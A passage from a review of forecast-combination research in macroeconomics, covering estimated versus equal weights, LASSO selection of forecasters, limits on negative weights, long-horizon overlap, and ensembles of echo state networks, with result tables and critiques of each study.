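where *T* is the number of observations, *b* the estimated coefficient on the extra variable, *s*ₓ² that variable's variance and *s*² the variance of the model's errors. The fraction *Tb*²*s*ₓ²/*s*² is a signal-to-noise ratio, and it equals the square of the *t*-statistic that researchers use to test whether the variable matters. A ratio of one means that the two models are equally accurate, and each should then get a weight of one half. With a *t*-statistic of 2, the ratio is 4 and the weights are 0.2 on the small model and 0.8 on the larger one, which has the same effect as multiplying the extra coefficient by 0.8. The larger model's weight rises as data accumulate, because its coefficient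 becomes more precise.

The estimated ratio tends to be too high, since even a variable with no predictive power has a squared *t*-statistic of about one on average. Clark and McCracken therefore also tried subtracting one from the ratio, setting any negative result to zero. For a *t*-statistic of 2, this raises the small model's weight from 0.20 to 0.25.

In simulations of US inflation, estimating the combination weight beat a plain average only when the larger model's extra variables were clearly useful. In one setting, the larger model had five extra variables and was as accurate as the small one. A quarter ahead, the plain average of the two had a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) 2.6% below the small model's, while the combination with an estimated weight was 1.8% below. In another setting, with much more informative variables and a horizon of a year, the estimated weight gave a relative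 MSFE of 0.73 and the plain average 0.77.

Clark and McCracken then forecast US core inflation, which excludes food and energy prices, from 1985 to mid-2006. They compared the small model with six larger ones, forecasting a quarter and a year ahead. The larger model beat the small one in only six of the twelve cases, but the combination with an estimated weight beat the larger model in all twelve. When the larger model had three extra factors, its relative MSFE a year ahead was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for both the plain average and the corrected weight. The plain average was usually at least as good as the other combinations, and sometimes far better. When the extra variables were the output gap and food and energy prices, the plain average had a relative MSFE of 0.87 a year ahead, compared with 1.02 for the corrected weight. Bayesian model averaging did worse than the plain average in every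 case.

The formulas have no settings to tune, and Clark and McCracken tried only three ways of combining the models, so hindsight is less of a concern than in the studies below. However, their claim that some combination beat the small model in every case depends on picking the best of the three after seeing the results. The forecasts also end before the financial crisis and the pandemic, and the gains come from a period when inflation was calm.

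### A hundred models at once

Two models need a single weight. For a pool of 119 models, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Improving the Simple Average Combined Forecast via Factor-Adjusted Regularization*, start from the plain average and let the data add corrections to it. Their combined forecast is

*f̄* + *b*₁(*f*₁ − *f̄*) + … + *b*ₙ(*f*ₙ − *f̄*),

where *f̄* is the plain average. They estimate the coefficients by regressing the average's past errors on each forecast's deviation from it. If no deviation helps, every coefficient is zero and the plain average remains. Whatever the coefficients are, the implied weights on the forecasts sum to one.

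Lee and Lee used LASSO, adaptive LASSO, ridge regression and boosting to keep the coefficients small. Boosting starts with the plain average, finds the forecast whose deviation from that average would most reduce the remaining errors, and adds a tiny fraction of its estimated effect. It repeats this up to 3,000 times, and forecasts it never selects keep a coefficient of zero.

Lee and Lee tested the method on five monthly US series from FRED-MD. Each of the 119 models forecast the series from one predictor. They used 120 months of data to fit the models, 480 to estimate the weights and 120 to evaluate the results, ending in December 2019. The table gives MSFEs relative to the plain average for horizons of one, two and three months, in that order. The middle column uses Diebold and Shin's version, which regresses the average's errors on the forecasts themselves instead of their deviations.

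| Series | Boosting on deviations | Boosting on forecasts | Unregularised regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real personal income | 0.96, 1.01, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 1.63, 1.45, 1.66 |
| Consumer prices | 0.88, 0.93, 1.01 | 0.99, 1.01, 0.99 | 2.06, 1.94, 1.90 |
| Consumption price index | 0.87, 0.93, 1.01 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 1.52, 1.66, 1.86 |
| Industrial production | 0.99, 1.09, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.94 | 1.54, 1.51, 1.48 |
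| Unemployment | 0.88, 0.88, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.93, 0.94 | 1.18, 1.14, 1.46 |

The unregularised regression, which is Granger and Ramanathan's method applied to all 119 forecasts, was between 14% and 106% worse than the plain average, and about 60% worse on average. Under ideal conditions, estimating that many weights from 480 months of data should raise the MSFE by only about a third, so a shortage of data was probably not the only problem. The best weights may well have changed over those forty years.

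Averaged over the five series, boosting on deviations had an MSFE about 9% below the plain average's at one month, but only 3% below at two months and 1% below at three. The other estimators' gains also shrank at longer horizons. Across all four estimators, Lee and Lee's method beat the plain average in 17 of 20 cases at one month, 12 at two months and 5 at three. Boosting on the forecasts themselves improved on the plain average by only about 3%, but did so at every horizon. These results are not encouraging for forecasts a year ahead, which Lee and Lee did not test.

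The paper takes its boosting settings from a textbook, so they were not tuned on the evaluation sample. It does not explain how the penalties for the LASSO and ridge versions were chosen. The main comparison includes twelve regularised methods and an appendix adds eight more, so picking the best result for each series would exaggerate the gain. The sample ends in 2019 to avoid the pandemic. For unemployment, the plain average was a weak benchmark, since a simple autoregression beat it by 4% to 5% at every horizon.

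### Past accuracy and current disagreement

Equal weights are not the only possible target. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, shrink towards weights based on past accuracy, and at the same time reduce the weight of any forecast that is far from today's average. In the simplest version, they choose non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise

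*w*₁²(*f*₁ − *f̄*)² + … + *w*ₙ²(*f*ₙ − *f̄*)² + *λ*[(*w*₁ − *p*₁)² + … + (*w*ₙ − *p*ₙ)²],

where *p*ᵢ is the weight that forecaster *i*'s record suggests. The terms before *λ* need no outcomes at all, only the current forecasts.

The three unemployment forecasts of 4.0%, 4.3% and 4.9% have an average of 4.4%. If their records are equally good and *λ* = 0.25, the weights are 0.29, 0.46 and 0.24, and the combined forecast is 4.36%. With no penalty, the middle forecast would get a weight of 0.91. If the forecasters' records instead suggested a weight of one half for the third and a quarter for each of the others, the third forecaster's final weight would rise from 0.24 to 0.34. Including the record therefore gives more weight to a forecaster who disagrees with the others but is usually right. Su and colleagues include the record partly because an unusual forecast may reflect private information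 rather than a mistake.

They tested the method on American SPF forecasts for the current and next quarters, from 2000 to mid-2025. For nominal GDP growth, the method's root mean squared error, averaged over the two horizons, was 4.1% lower than the plain average's. The error of a stacking regression, a machine-learning method that regresses past outcomes on the forecasts, was 72% higher than the plain average's. The next table shows relative MSFEs, which are the squared ratios of these errors.

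| Series and horizon | Su and colleagues' method | Inverse-MSFE weights | Stacking regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, current quarter | 0.89 | 1.04 | 6.4 |
| GDP growth, next quarter | 0.93 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| Change in unemployment, current quarter | 0.85 | 0.93 | 17.2 |
| Change in unemployment, next quarter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Consumer price inflation, current quarter | 0.88 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
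| Consumer price inflation, next quarter | 0.99 | 1.03 | 1.8 |

The stacking regression did badly even though it used a ridge penalty. That penalty pulls the weights towards zero, not towards equality, and nothing makes them sum to one. Su and colleagues also tried an older method that shrinks regression weights towards equal ones. They left it out of their results because it did worse than weights based on error variances and a single shared correlation. Those weights also trailed the plain average on all three series. Shrinking towards equal weights evidently doesn't always help when the record is short and the panel keeps changing. In their other test, a fixed set of competition teams forecast Walmart's sales, and most weights based on past accuracy beat the plain average.

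Su and colleagues tuned the method fairly, choosing *λ* for each quarter using only the preceding 16 quarters and averaging six versions of the method instead of reporting the best one. Theirs is the only study here whose evaluation includes the pandemic, which makes the unemployment results hard to interpret. An error of nine points in the second quarter of 2020 alone would add about 0.8 to the MSFE over 102 quarters, much more than the errors of ordinary quarters contribute. The differences between methods for the next quarter's unemployment rate, including the stacking regression's only win, may largely reflect how each method happened to do in that one quarter of 2020.

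### Keeping only a few forecasters

Diebold and Shin reached a more radical conclusion about the European SPF, which is that a forecaster should ignore most of the panel. Their method, the partially egalitarian LASSO, has two steps:

1. Regress past outcomes on all *N* forecasts with a LASSO penalty, which sets many of the weights to zero. This works even with more forecasters than past outcomes.
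2. Keep the *k* forecasters whose weights are not zero and shrink their weights towards 1/*k*, using a second penalty or simply averaging their forecasts.

A single regression with both penalties would be more elegant, but the minimum is hard to find because the number of included forecasters changes abruptly when a weight reaches zero.

Diebold and Shin applied the method to euro area growth forecasts from the 23 people who had answered the survey most often, filling in the quarters they had missed. The forecasts looked six to eight months ahead, because the survey's one-year horizon starts from the latest published figure. Diebold and Shin estimated the weights over a rolling window of 20 quarters, shorter at the start, and evaluated the results over 65 quarters, from late 2000 to the end of 2016.

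The first test used 200 values of each penalty and reported the one that gave the smallest error in the evaluation sample. Even with that advantage, ordinary ridge and LASSO regressions did slightly worse than the plain average. Shrinking all 23 weights towards equality only matched the plain average, because the best penalty was strong enough to make the weights equal. Only the two-step versions, which dropped some forecasters and then combined the rest, improved on the plain average. They kept about three forecasters on average, and the best way to combine those was to average them.

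Nobody could have known those penalties beforehand, so Diebold and Shin looked for a rule with the same structure that doesn't require choosing a penalty. At each date, it averages the forecasts of every possible group of up to six forecasters, which gives 145,498 averages, and uses the group whose average did best over the last 20 quarters. This is close to the drop-and-average method that Elliott and Liao tested in simulations. A more flexible version also uses past data to choose how many quarters to look back.

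| Forecast | Root MSFE | Relative MSFE | Choices made with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 23 | 1.50 | 1.00 | None |
| LASSO, then average | 1.40 | 0.87 | Penalty |
| Best group, 20 quarters | 1.44 | 0.92 | Design of the rule |
| Best group, 2 quarters | 1.36 | 0.82 | Design and window |
| Best group, window chosen from past data | 1.38 | 0.85 | Design of the rule |
| Best single forecaster | 1.40 | 0.87 | Identity of the forecaster |

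The usable versions had MSFEs 8% and 15% lower than the plain average's, but neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.27 and 0.11). Diebold and Shin also designed these versions partly with hindsight, having learned from the same 65 quarters that small groups with equal weights work well. They report results for nearly sixty versions of their methods but don't adjust the *p*-values for the number of versions.

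The timing raises another doubt. The first forecast they evaluated was for growth up to the fourth quarter of 2000 and came from that year's second-quarter survey. According to the dates they give, its weights used errors up to the third quarter, so a forecaster would have had to wait several months after the survey to combine the forecasts. This matters most for the version that performed best among the usable ones. It usually followed one or two people and chose a window of only two quarters on average, so most or all of the errors it used would not have been known when the survey took place.

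The groups of selected forecasters changed over time. They often excluded the forecaster with the best overall record and, after the 2008–2009 recession, sometimes included two of the worst. Forecasters tended to stay selected for several quarters, so their recent records contained some lasting information. But selection by the LASSO, which accounts for how well forecasters complement one another, did slightly worse than ranking them by their own past errors.

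### How far below zero?

Forbidding negative weights is another way to drop forecasters. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, asked whether zero is the best limit. In one of their examples, three forecasts have error variances of 1, 3 and 5 and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. The optimal weights, about 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4, give an MSFE of 0.46. If no weight may fall below −0.1, the best weights are 1.2, −0.1 and −0.1, and the MSFE rises to 0.73. If no weight may be negative, the first forecast gets all the weight and the MSFE is 1.00.

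Those figures assume that the forecaster knows the covariances. When the weights are estimated, a lower limit on them also removes some of their noise, so the best limit balances this reduction against the bias it adds. Radchenko and colleagues simulated a pair of forecasts whose optimal weight was −0.29 and estimated the weight from 30 observations. The best limit was −0.26, which cut the variance of the estimated weight by about 60% and added little bias. A limit of zero removed nearly all the variance but kept the weight about 0.29 too high.

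They tried five ways of limiting the weights on forecasts from the European SPF. Three estimate the weights first, then raise those below the limit and rescale the rest. The fourth imposes the limit during the estimation. The fifth limits the sum of the weights' absolute values, so that a limit of 2, for example, allows weights of 1.5 and −0.5. It gave the best results, and the table shows its MSFE relative to equal weights over the last 16 quarters of a sample ending in mid-2018.

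| Series and horizon | No limit | No negative weights | Limit chosen from past data | Best limit in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year | 8.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Inflation, 2 years | 3.81 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GDP growth, 1 year | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GDP growth, 2 years | 5.34 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Unemployment, 1 year | 1.07 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Unemployment, 2 years | 4.63 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

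Without a limit, the weights were extreme, ranging from −30 to 25 for growth two years ahead. Forbidding negative weights, which requires no tuning, was enough to beat the plain average in all six cases. Choosing the limit from earlier data brought a large further gain only for unemployment. With the limit chosen this way, the gains over the plain average were 9% to 13% for inflation, 12% to 22% for growth and 13% to 54% for unemployment, but the gains for inflation and for unemployment two years ahead were not statistically significant.

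The hindsight column shows that choosing the limit on the evaluation sample would overstate the gains. For unemployment a year ahead, the best limit in hindsight cut the MSFE by 80%, while a forecaster choosing the limit from past data would have cut it by 54%. Even the usable figures contain some hindsight, because Radchenko and colleagues could tell only afterwards which of the five methods worked best. With the limit chosen from past data, the three methods that trim the weights after estimating them did worse than equal weights on inflation at both horizons, by 4% to 24%.

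Sixteen quarters contain only two separate two-year periods, and euro area unemployment fell for most of that time. A forecaster who was rightly optimistic about jobs one year was likely to be right again the next, which favours any method that gives more weight to forecasters with a good recent record. The sample ends before the pandemic, so it can't show whether those forecasters stayed ahead during it. Diebold and Shin's growth results come from the same survey and partly the same years, so the two methods' success on European growth is not fully independent evidence.

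## What changes when the horizon is a year or more?

Estimated weights usually become less reliable as the horizon grows, because there are fewer independent forecast errors to estimate them from. The models' forecasts also tend to converge on the same long-run average, so the possible gain from getting the weights right often shrinks. Weights that suit a forecast for next quarter may also be wrong for one two years ahead.

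### Forecasts drift towards the average

A stationary series keeps returning to a fixed long-run average, as output growth roughly does. An autoregression with one lag and a coefficient of *α* forecasts that today's distance from the average will shrink by the same proportion every quarter. Its forecast for *h* quarters ahead is

average + *α*ʰ × (latest value − average).

In the table, growth is −2%, compared with an average of 2%, and unemployment is 8%, compared with an average of 5%. Each series has two models that differ only in their coefficients.

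| Quarters ahead | Growth, *α* = 0.4 | Growth, *α* = 0.2 | Gap | Unemployment, *α* = 0.9 | Unemployment, *α* = 0.8 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 7.70 | 7.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1.90 | 1.99 | 0.10 | 6.97 | 6.23 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 6.29 | 5.50 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 5.36 | 5.03 | 0.33 |

The growth forecasts are almost identical after a year. The unemployment forecasts move further apart for about two years before they converge, because unemployment is much more persistent. Forecasts from models with different long-run averages never fully converge, and a random walk does not revert to an average. A pool can therefore stay diverse at long horizons, but mainly for persistent series or when its models make different assumptions about the long run.

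When the forecasts do converge, the choice of weights has little effect on accuracy, but estimating them still adds about as much error. Suppose the best weight on each growth model is somewhere between zero and one. A quarter ahead, putting all the weight on the wrong model raises the MSFE by at most 4% of the variance of growth. A year ahead, the same mistake raises it by less than 0.1% of that variance. Estimating the weight from 60 outcomes adds about 1.7% to the MSFE at either horizon, even without the overlap problem described below.

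The estimated weight becomes erratic, as it does whenever two forecasts are very similar. If the true coefficient is 0.3, the estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 0.6 for forecasts a quarter ahead and more than 5 for forecasts a year ahead.

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested how far ahead professional forecasts are more informative than the long-run average. They used mean forecasts for the G7 countries and the euro area, up to six quarters ahead, collected by the firm Consensus Economics between 1996 and 2016. One test compares the mean squared forecast error with the variance of the outcome, and the other checks whether forecasts and outcomes are positively correlated.

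For quarterly GDP growth, the median limit across countries was 1.5 quarters on the first test and 2 on the second. For changes in three-month interest rates, it was 2 quarters on both tests. The limit for inflation was 3 quarters, but those forecasts cover price changes over a whole year, part of which has already passed at that horizon. The longer US inflation forecasts made in 2016 settled near 2.3%, close to the 2.27% average over the evaluation period.

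These limits are probably too short. When Breitung and Knüppel simulated an autoregression that stayed predictable for at least four quarters, their tests detected this in only 1% to 3% of runs. The limit also depends on the measure of growth. They cite earlier work by Galbraith and Tkacz in which forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were barely informative beyond one quarter, but forecasts of year-on-year growth were informative for about four quarters.

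Advance information can also extend the limit. Forecasts of Japanese inflation were informative at least six quarters ahead when the sample included large changes in sales tax, which governments announce well in advance. Still, *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?* aptly compares economic forecasters with meteorologists, who rarely publish forecasts beyond the horizon where they are no more informative than the long-run average.

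### Forty quarters, five separate periods

Suppose that every quarter a forecaster predicts growth over the next two years. Successive forecasts share seven of their eight quarters, so a single recession can cause large errors in several forecasts in a row. Forty quarters of outcomes contain only five two-year periods that don't overlap.

Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, worked out how much this overlap matters. For an autoregression with one lag, the error of an *h*-quarter forecast is the latest shock, plus *α* times the shock before it, plus *α*² times the one before that, and so on back to the date of the forecast. If *α* is small, the older shocks fade and neighbouring errors have little in common. If *α* is close to one, or the forecast is for total growth over the whole period, all the shocks count about equally and the overlap is severe.

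Hansen's result for regression coefficients also applies to weights. With *m* models and *T* outcomes, the usual cost of estimation, about (*m* − 1)/*T*, is multiplied by

1 + 2[*ρ*(1 − 1/*h*) + *ρ*²(1 − 2/*h*) + … + *ρ*ʰ⁻¹(1/*h*)],

where *ρ* is the correlation between the gap separating two models' forecasts in one quarter and the same gap in the next. The formula assumes that all the shocks within the horizon count equally.

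| Persistence of the gaps, *ρ* | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

With five models and 40 outcomes, estimating the weights adds about 10% to the MSFE of a one-quarter forecast. Two years ahead, it adds 25% if *ρ* is 0.5 and 62% if *ρ* is 0.9. The approximation is rough for increases this large. Persistent gaps between the models' forecasts are common in practice, since a model whose forecast is more optimistic than the others this quarter usually produces a more optimistic one next quarter too.

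Overlap also makes successive errors strongly correlated, but at long horizons this correlation can't be used to predict the next error. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* proposes adding a fraction of the previous combined error to the next combined forecast, which often improves accuracy more than combining did. For a two-year forecast, though, the latest known error comes from a forecast made two years earlier, and the two forecasts cover no quarters in common. Only a lasting bias or some other flaw in the models would connect their errors. For the same reason, the weights can reflect only how well the models were forecasting two years ago.

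### Separate weights for each horizon

A model that forecasts well a quarter ahead may add little to a combined forecast a year ahead. Using simulated samples of 50 observations, Hansen combined an estimated autoregression with a forecast that always equals the long-run average. The best weight on the autoregression was close to one for forecasts one period ahead, but at twelve periods it was close to zero unless the series was very persistent. Clark and McCracken's formula for combining a small model with a larger one gives a similar pattern. With a coefficient of 0.5 and 50 observations, the weight on the autoregression falls from 0.94 a quarter ahead to about 0.16 a year ahead, before adjusting for overlap.

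Hansen recommends estimating the weights separately for each horizon *h* by leave-*h*-out cross-validation. For every date in the sample, the forecaster refits each model without that date or the *h* − 1 observations on either side of it, then records the model's error in predicting the omitted outcome. The forecaster then chooses non-negative weights that sum to one and minimise the average squared error of the combined forecast. Ordinary cross-validation leaves out only the date itself. At long horizons, the neighbouring observations contain many of the same shocks, so they partly reveal the omitted outcome and make large models look better than they are.

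Cheng and Hansen (2015), in *Forecasting with factor-augmented regression*, tested this method on 143 quarterly US series from 1960 to 2008. They used models with between zero and 50 factors and fitted the models and weights on a rolling window of 100 quarters. The table gives the median MSFE across the series relative to that of a single five-factor model, calculated from the root mean squared errors they report.

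| Method | One quarter | Two quarters | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-*h*-out weights | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Leave-one-out weights | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Equal weights | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian model averaging | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| One regression with every factor | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1.14 |

Estimated weights can still work at long horizons. Leave-*h*-out weights had a lower median than equal weights at every horizon, although the difference narrowed from about 5% to 3%. Allowing for overlap helped more as the horizon grew. In simulations eight periods ahead with strongly correlated errors, the MSFE of leave-*h*-out weights was about 3% lower than that of the best alternative Cheng and Hansen mention, which ignores the overlap.

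Two features of the test favoured estimated weights. First, the pool contained many models with dozens of factors, which fit the past closely but forecast badly, and equal weights gave them as much influence as the good ones. The accuracy of equal weights depended heavily on which models were in the pool in Cheng and Hansen's simulations, as it did in Qian and colleagues'. Second, cross-validation calculates the weights from the data used to fit the models, so it needs no separate record of past forecasts. This provides more observations, but the refitted models use data from after each omitted date as well as before it, which is risky if the relationships change. Cross-validation can't be used with survey forecasts, because human forecasters can't be refitted to past data.

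### Iterated and direct forecasts

There are two ways to make a model forecast several quarters ahead. An iterated forecast applies a one-quarter-ahead model repeatedly, using each forecast as the starting point for the next. For example, if unemployment is 8%, its average is 5%, and the model predicts that 90% of the gap will remain after each quarter, the forecasts for the next four quarters are 7.70%, 7.43%, 7.19% and 6.97%.

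A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon. To forecast a year ahead, the researcher regresses unemployment four quarters later on unemployment today and skips the quarters in between. If the slope is 0.5, the forecast is 6.5%. The one-quarter model implies a slope of 0.9⁴, or 0.66, so the two methods give different forecasts. Either the one-quarter model leaves something out, and iterating compounds the mistake, or the estimate of 0.5 is inaccurate because the regression errors overlap.

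Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, compared the two methods on 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002. They made most of the forecasts from 1979 onwards and re-estimated the models every month. The table gives the average MSFE of direct forecasts relative to iterated ones, so a value above 1 means the iterated forecasts were more accurate on average.

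| Series | Lags in the model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 35 for prices, wages and money | 4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35 for prices, wages and money | 12 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| The other 135 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| The other 135 | 12 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |

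Much of the theoretical literature had favoured direct forecasts because they are less sensitive to a badly specified model. In these data, the extra noise in estimating them usually outweighed that advantage, especially two years ahead. Direct forecasts did do better for prices, wages and money when the models had only four lags, because these series depend on earlier values that a one-step model with four lags leaves out. With twelve lags, this advantage disappeared. Vector autoregressions for 2,000 random pairs of series gave similar results.

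Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, reach a compatible conclusion from theory and simulations. Iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, where estimation error matters most, while direct forecasts may do better when a model describes the dynamics badly.

The trade-off is also relevant to combination weights, although neither study tests them. Estimating separate weights for each horizon resembles direct forecasting, in that the weights suit the horizon better but the forecaster must estimate them from overlapping errors. A natural compromise would be to shrink the weights towards equality or towards those for a shorter horizon.

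### An ensemble that learns from its own forecasts

Łapiński and Ziółkowski (2025), in *Ensembled Direct Multi-Step forecasting methodology with comparison on macroeconomic and financial data*, report a much larger gain from a method they call direct, which reduced forecast errors by an average of 33.32% on macroeconomic and financial series. This figure compares two versions of the same ensemble, so it does not measure how much the ensemble improves on a single model.

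The ensemble has five members: a linear regression, a quadratic regression, a forecast based on the median past growth rate, exponential smoothing with a trend, and a type of neural network called an LSTM. To set the weights, Łapiński and Ziółkowski fit each model on the first 80% of the available data and measure its average absolute error on the last 20%. They then refit the models on all of the data and combine their forecasts. A model's weight is

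(1 − its share of the five models' total error) / 4.

This formula keeps the weights fairly close to equal. No model can have a weight above 0.25, even with perfect forecasts. If the models' average errors were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the best would get 0.24 and the worst 0.13. If their root mean squared errors had the same proportions, inverse-MSFE weights would be about 0.70 and 0.01.

The benchmark version iterates the fitted models over the whole horizon. The new version stops after one year, adds the combined forecasts to the data as if they were outcomes, refits the models, recalculates the weights and continues to year five. It repeats these steps there before forecasting the remaining years. For stock indices, it stops after one month and five months. The new version is not direct forecasting as Marcellino and colleagues define it, because a direct model never uses a forecast as an input.

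Retraining the models on the ensemble's own forecasts adds no new information about the economy. A straight line refitted to points on that same line would not change, so any effect comes from pulling each model towards the group average. Retraining also changes what the weights measure. They are based on the last 20% of the data, and the annual unemployment data leave 12 observations for training, so the first weights depend on two or three outcomes. Once the ensemble has added five years of forecasts, that last 20% consists entirely of its own forecasts. From then on, models get more weight for agreeing with the ensemble's earlier forecasts, whether or not those were accurate.

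The table gives the average error of the iterated ensemble, then that of the retrained one, with the percentage reduction in brackets.

| Indicator | Annual data | Quarterly data | Monthly data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1.06, 0.66 (38%) | 1.19, 0.84 (29%) | – |
| Employment | 0.08, 0.07 (−2%) | – | 10.65, 3.46 (68%) |
| Nominal GDP | – | 0.89, 0.32 (64%) | – |
| Real GDP | – | 0.038, 0.033 (12%) | – |
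| Industrial production | 0.19, 0.17 (10%) | 0.16, 0.14 (11%) | 0.23, 0.16 (31%) |
| Consumer prices | – | – | 2.30, 0.85 (63%) |
| Consumer prices by category | – | – | 0.07, 0.06 (14%) |
| Wholesale and producer prices | 15.59, 8.46 (46%) | – | – |
| Long-term interest rates | 6.51, 3.21 (51%) | 8.90, 3.93 (56%) | 8.05, 3.58 (56%) |
| Short-term interest rates | 9.61, 5.79 (40%) | 5.89, 3.02 (49%) | 9.91, 3.99 (60%) |
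| Population | 0.08, 0.06 (16%) | – | – |

The headline figure is the average of these 19 results and six more for individual stock indices, where forecasts improved by about 20%. The macroeconomic results alone average a 37% improvement. Weighting all 25 results by the number of series behind them lowers the overall figure to about 28%. The entry for annual employment must contain a mistake, because it shows the error falling from 0.08 to 0.07 but also getting 2% worse.

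The errors are fractions, so 0.66 appears to mean 66%, and many are very large. The iterated ensemble missed monthly employment by an average of 1,065%, and the retrained one by 346%. Łapiński and Ziółkowski divide each miss by the forecast instead of the outcome, so a positive forecast that is too high can never have an error above 100%. The employment forecasts must therefore have been far too low, in some cases probably close to zero. A forecast of no change in employment would almost certainly have been more accurate. The largest gains most likely arose because some models extrapolated a short trend over decades, and retraining them on an average made the worst forecasts less extreme.

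Łapiński and Ziółkowski do not break the errors down by horizon, but average them over test periods of 30 to 50 years for annual data and roughly 10 to 25 years for quarterly and monthly data. For macroeconomic series, the versions with and without retraining follow the same steps for the first year, so retraining cannot improve a forecast made one year ahead. The averaged errors do not show how large any gain is at two years.

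Each data set also has only one split between training and testing, so the ensemble forecasts from only one date. The quarterly unemployment results cover 49 countries, but that does not make up for the single starting date, because all the forecasts start in 2002 and run through the same financial crisis and pandemic. Łapiński and Ziółkowski also removed series with unusually large errors, such as Brazilian consumer prices, and chose the absolute error for setting weights because it gave the best final results.

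The paper calls synergy between combining and retraining "the only plausible explanation" for the improvement, partly because earlier studies found only small gains from direct forecasting. But those studies tested a different procedure. The paper does not report the five models' individual errors with and without retraining, which are needed to separate the two effects. It also gives no results for equal weights or a no-change forecast, so it cannot show whether the estimated weights helped or whether either ensemble was worth using.

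## Do combined forecasts beat single models on output and unemployment?

Combined forecasts of output often beat a simple autoregression, but the gain from a plain average is tiny a year ahead and disappears at two years. Some combinations with estimated weights have done much better, though in the most striking recent test the weighting mainly selected a few good models and dropped the rest. Most studies of unemployment forecasts compare one combination with another, so there is little evidence on whether combining beats a good single model, and almost none for forecasts more than a year ahead.

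### A thousand random networks

Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2026), in *From Many Models, One*, report some of the largest gains for US output. They forecast quarterly GDP growth one quarter ahead with echo state networks, a type of neural network whose internal connections are random and never trained.

Each network has a "reservoir" of 30 to 120 internal values, called states, which together summarise the recent past. When new data arrive, the states change according to

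new states = *α* × old states + (1 − *α*) × tanh(random mixture of old states and new data),

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The leak rate *α* controls how slowly the states change. The forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of the states, and these output coefficients are the only ones the researchers estimate. The larger networks have 120 of them and only 72 quarters of data to fit, so the estimation includes a ridge penalty that keeps them small.

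Two networks with identical settings give different forecasts because their random connections differ, so relying on a single network is risky. Creating a large pool is easy, however. Ballarin and colleagues built four pools of 1,000 networks from each of four network designs. For each design, the networks in one pool differ only in their random connections, while those in the other three also differ in the leak rate, the ridge penalty or both. All 16 pools use the same 20 monthly and 13 daily series, including industrial production, interest rates and share prices.

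The researchers fitted the networks on data for 1990 to 2007 and then left them unchanged. They recalculated the weights every quarter from 2008 to 2019, using seven methods. The plain average and the median ignore the networks' records. Rolling-MSFE weights are inversely proportional to each network's MSFE over the last four quarters. Follow-the-leader puts all the weight on the network with the smallest total squared error so far. The other three methods are versions of Hedge. One has a fixed learning rate, one has a rate that falls steadily, and the third, AdaHedge, calculates the rate from past losses:

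*η* = ln(*N*) / *G*.

Here *N* is the number of networks and *G* is a running total. Each quarter adds to *G* the difference between the weighted average of the networks' losses and

−(1/*η*) × ln[*w*₁ exp(−*η* × loss₁) + … + *w*ₙ exp(−*η* × lossₙ)].

This difference is zero when all the networks do equally well and grows when their losses differ. AdaHedge therefore responds strongly at first and less strongly later, without anyone having to choose a learning rate.

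The paper reports MSFEs relative to a forecast that always equals average growth in the fitting period. The next table restates them relative to a one-lag autoregression, which is harder to beat because its MSFE was 24% lower than that of the constant forecast. The final column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers redrew every pool 100 times. It uses a different benchmark, a single network that they chose by cross-validation on pre-2008 data and kept throughout.

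| Weights | Average relative MSFE against the autoregression | Lowest and highest | Ensembles that beat the autoregression, of 16 | Average relative MSFE against the network chosen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.14 | 0.97 to 1.28 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Plain average | 1.06 | 0.96 to 1.21 | 4 | 1.19 |
| Rolling MSFE | 1.04 | 0.96 to 1.21 | 6 | 1.16 |
| Hedge, fixed rate | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.11 | 13 | 1.01 |
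| Hedge, falling rate | 0.88 | 0.74 to 1.12 | 13 | 0.98 |
| Follow-the-leader | 0.83 | 0.61 to 1.20 | 14 | 0.87 |
| AdaHedge | 0.76 | 0.64 to 0.94 | 16 | 0.85 |

Four single networks from the team's earlier work had MSFEs between 0.90 and 1.28 times the autoregression's, and the ratios for two factor models were 1.11 and 1.47. The plain average of all thousand networks did better than most of these, but in all 16 cases it did worse than the single network chosen beforehand, in 2007.

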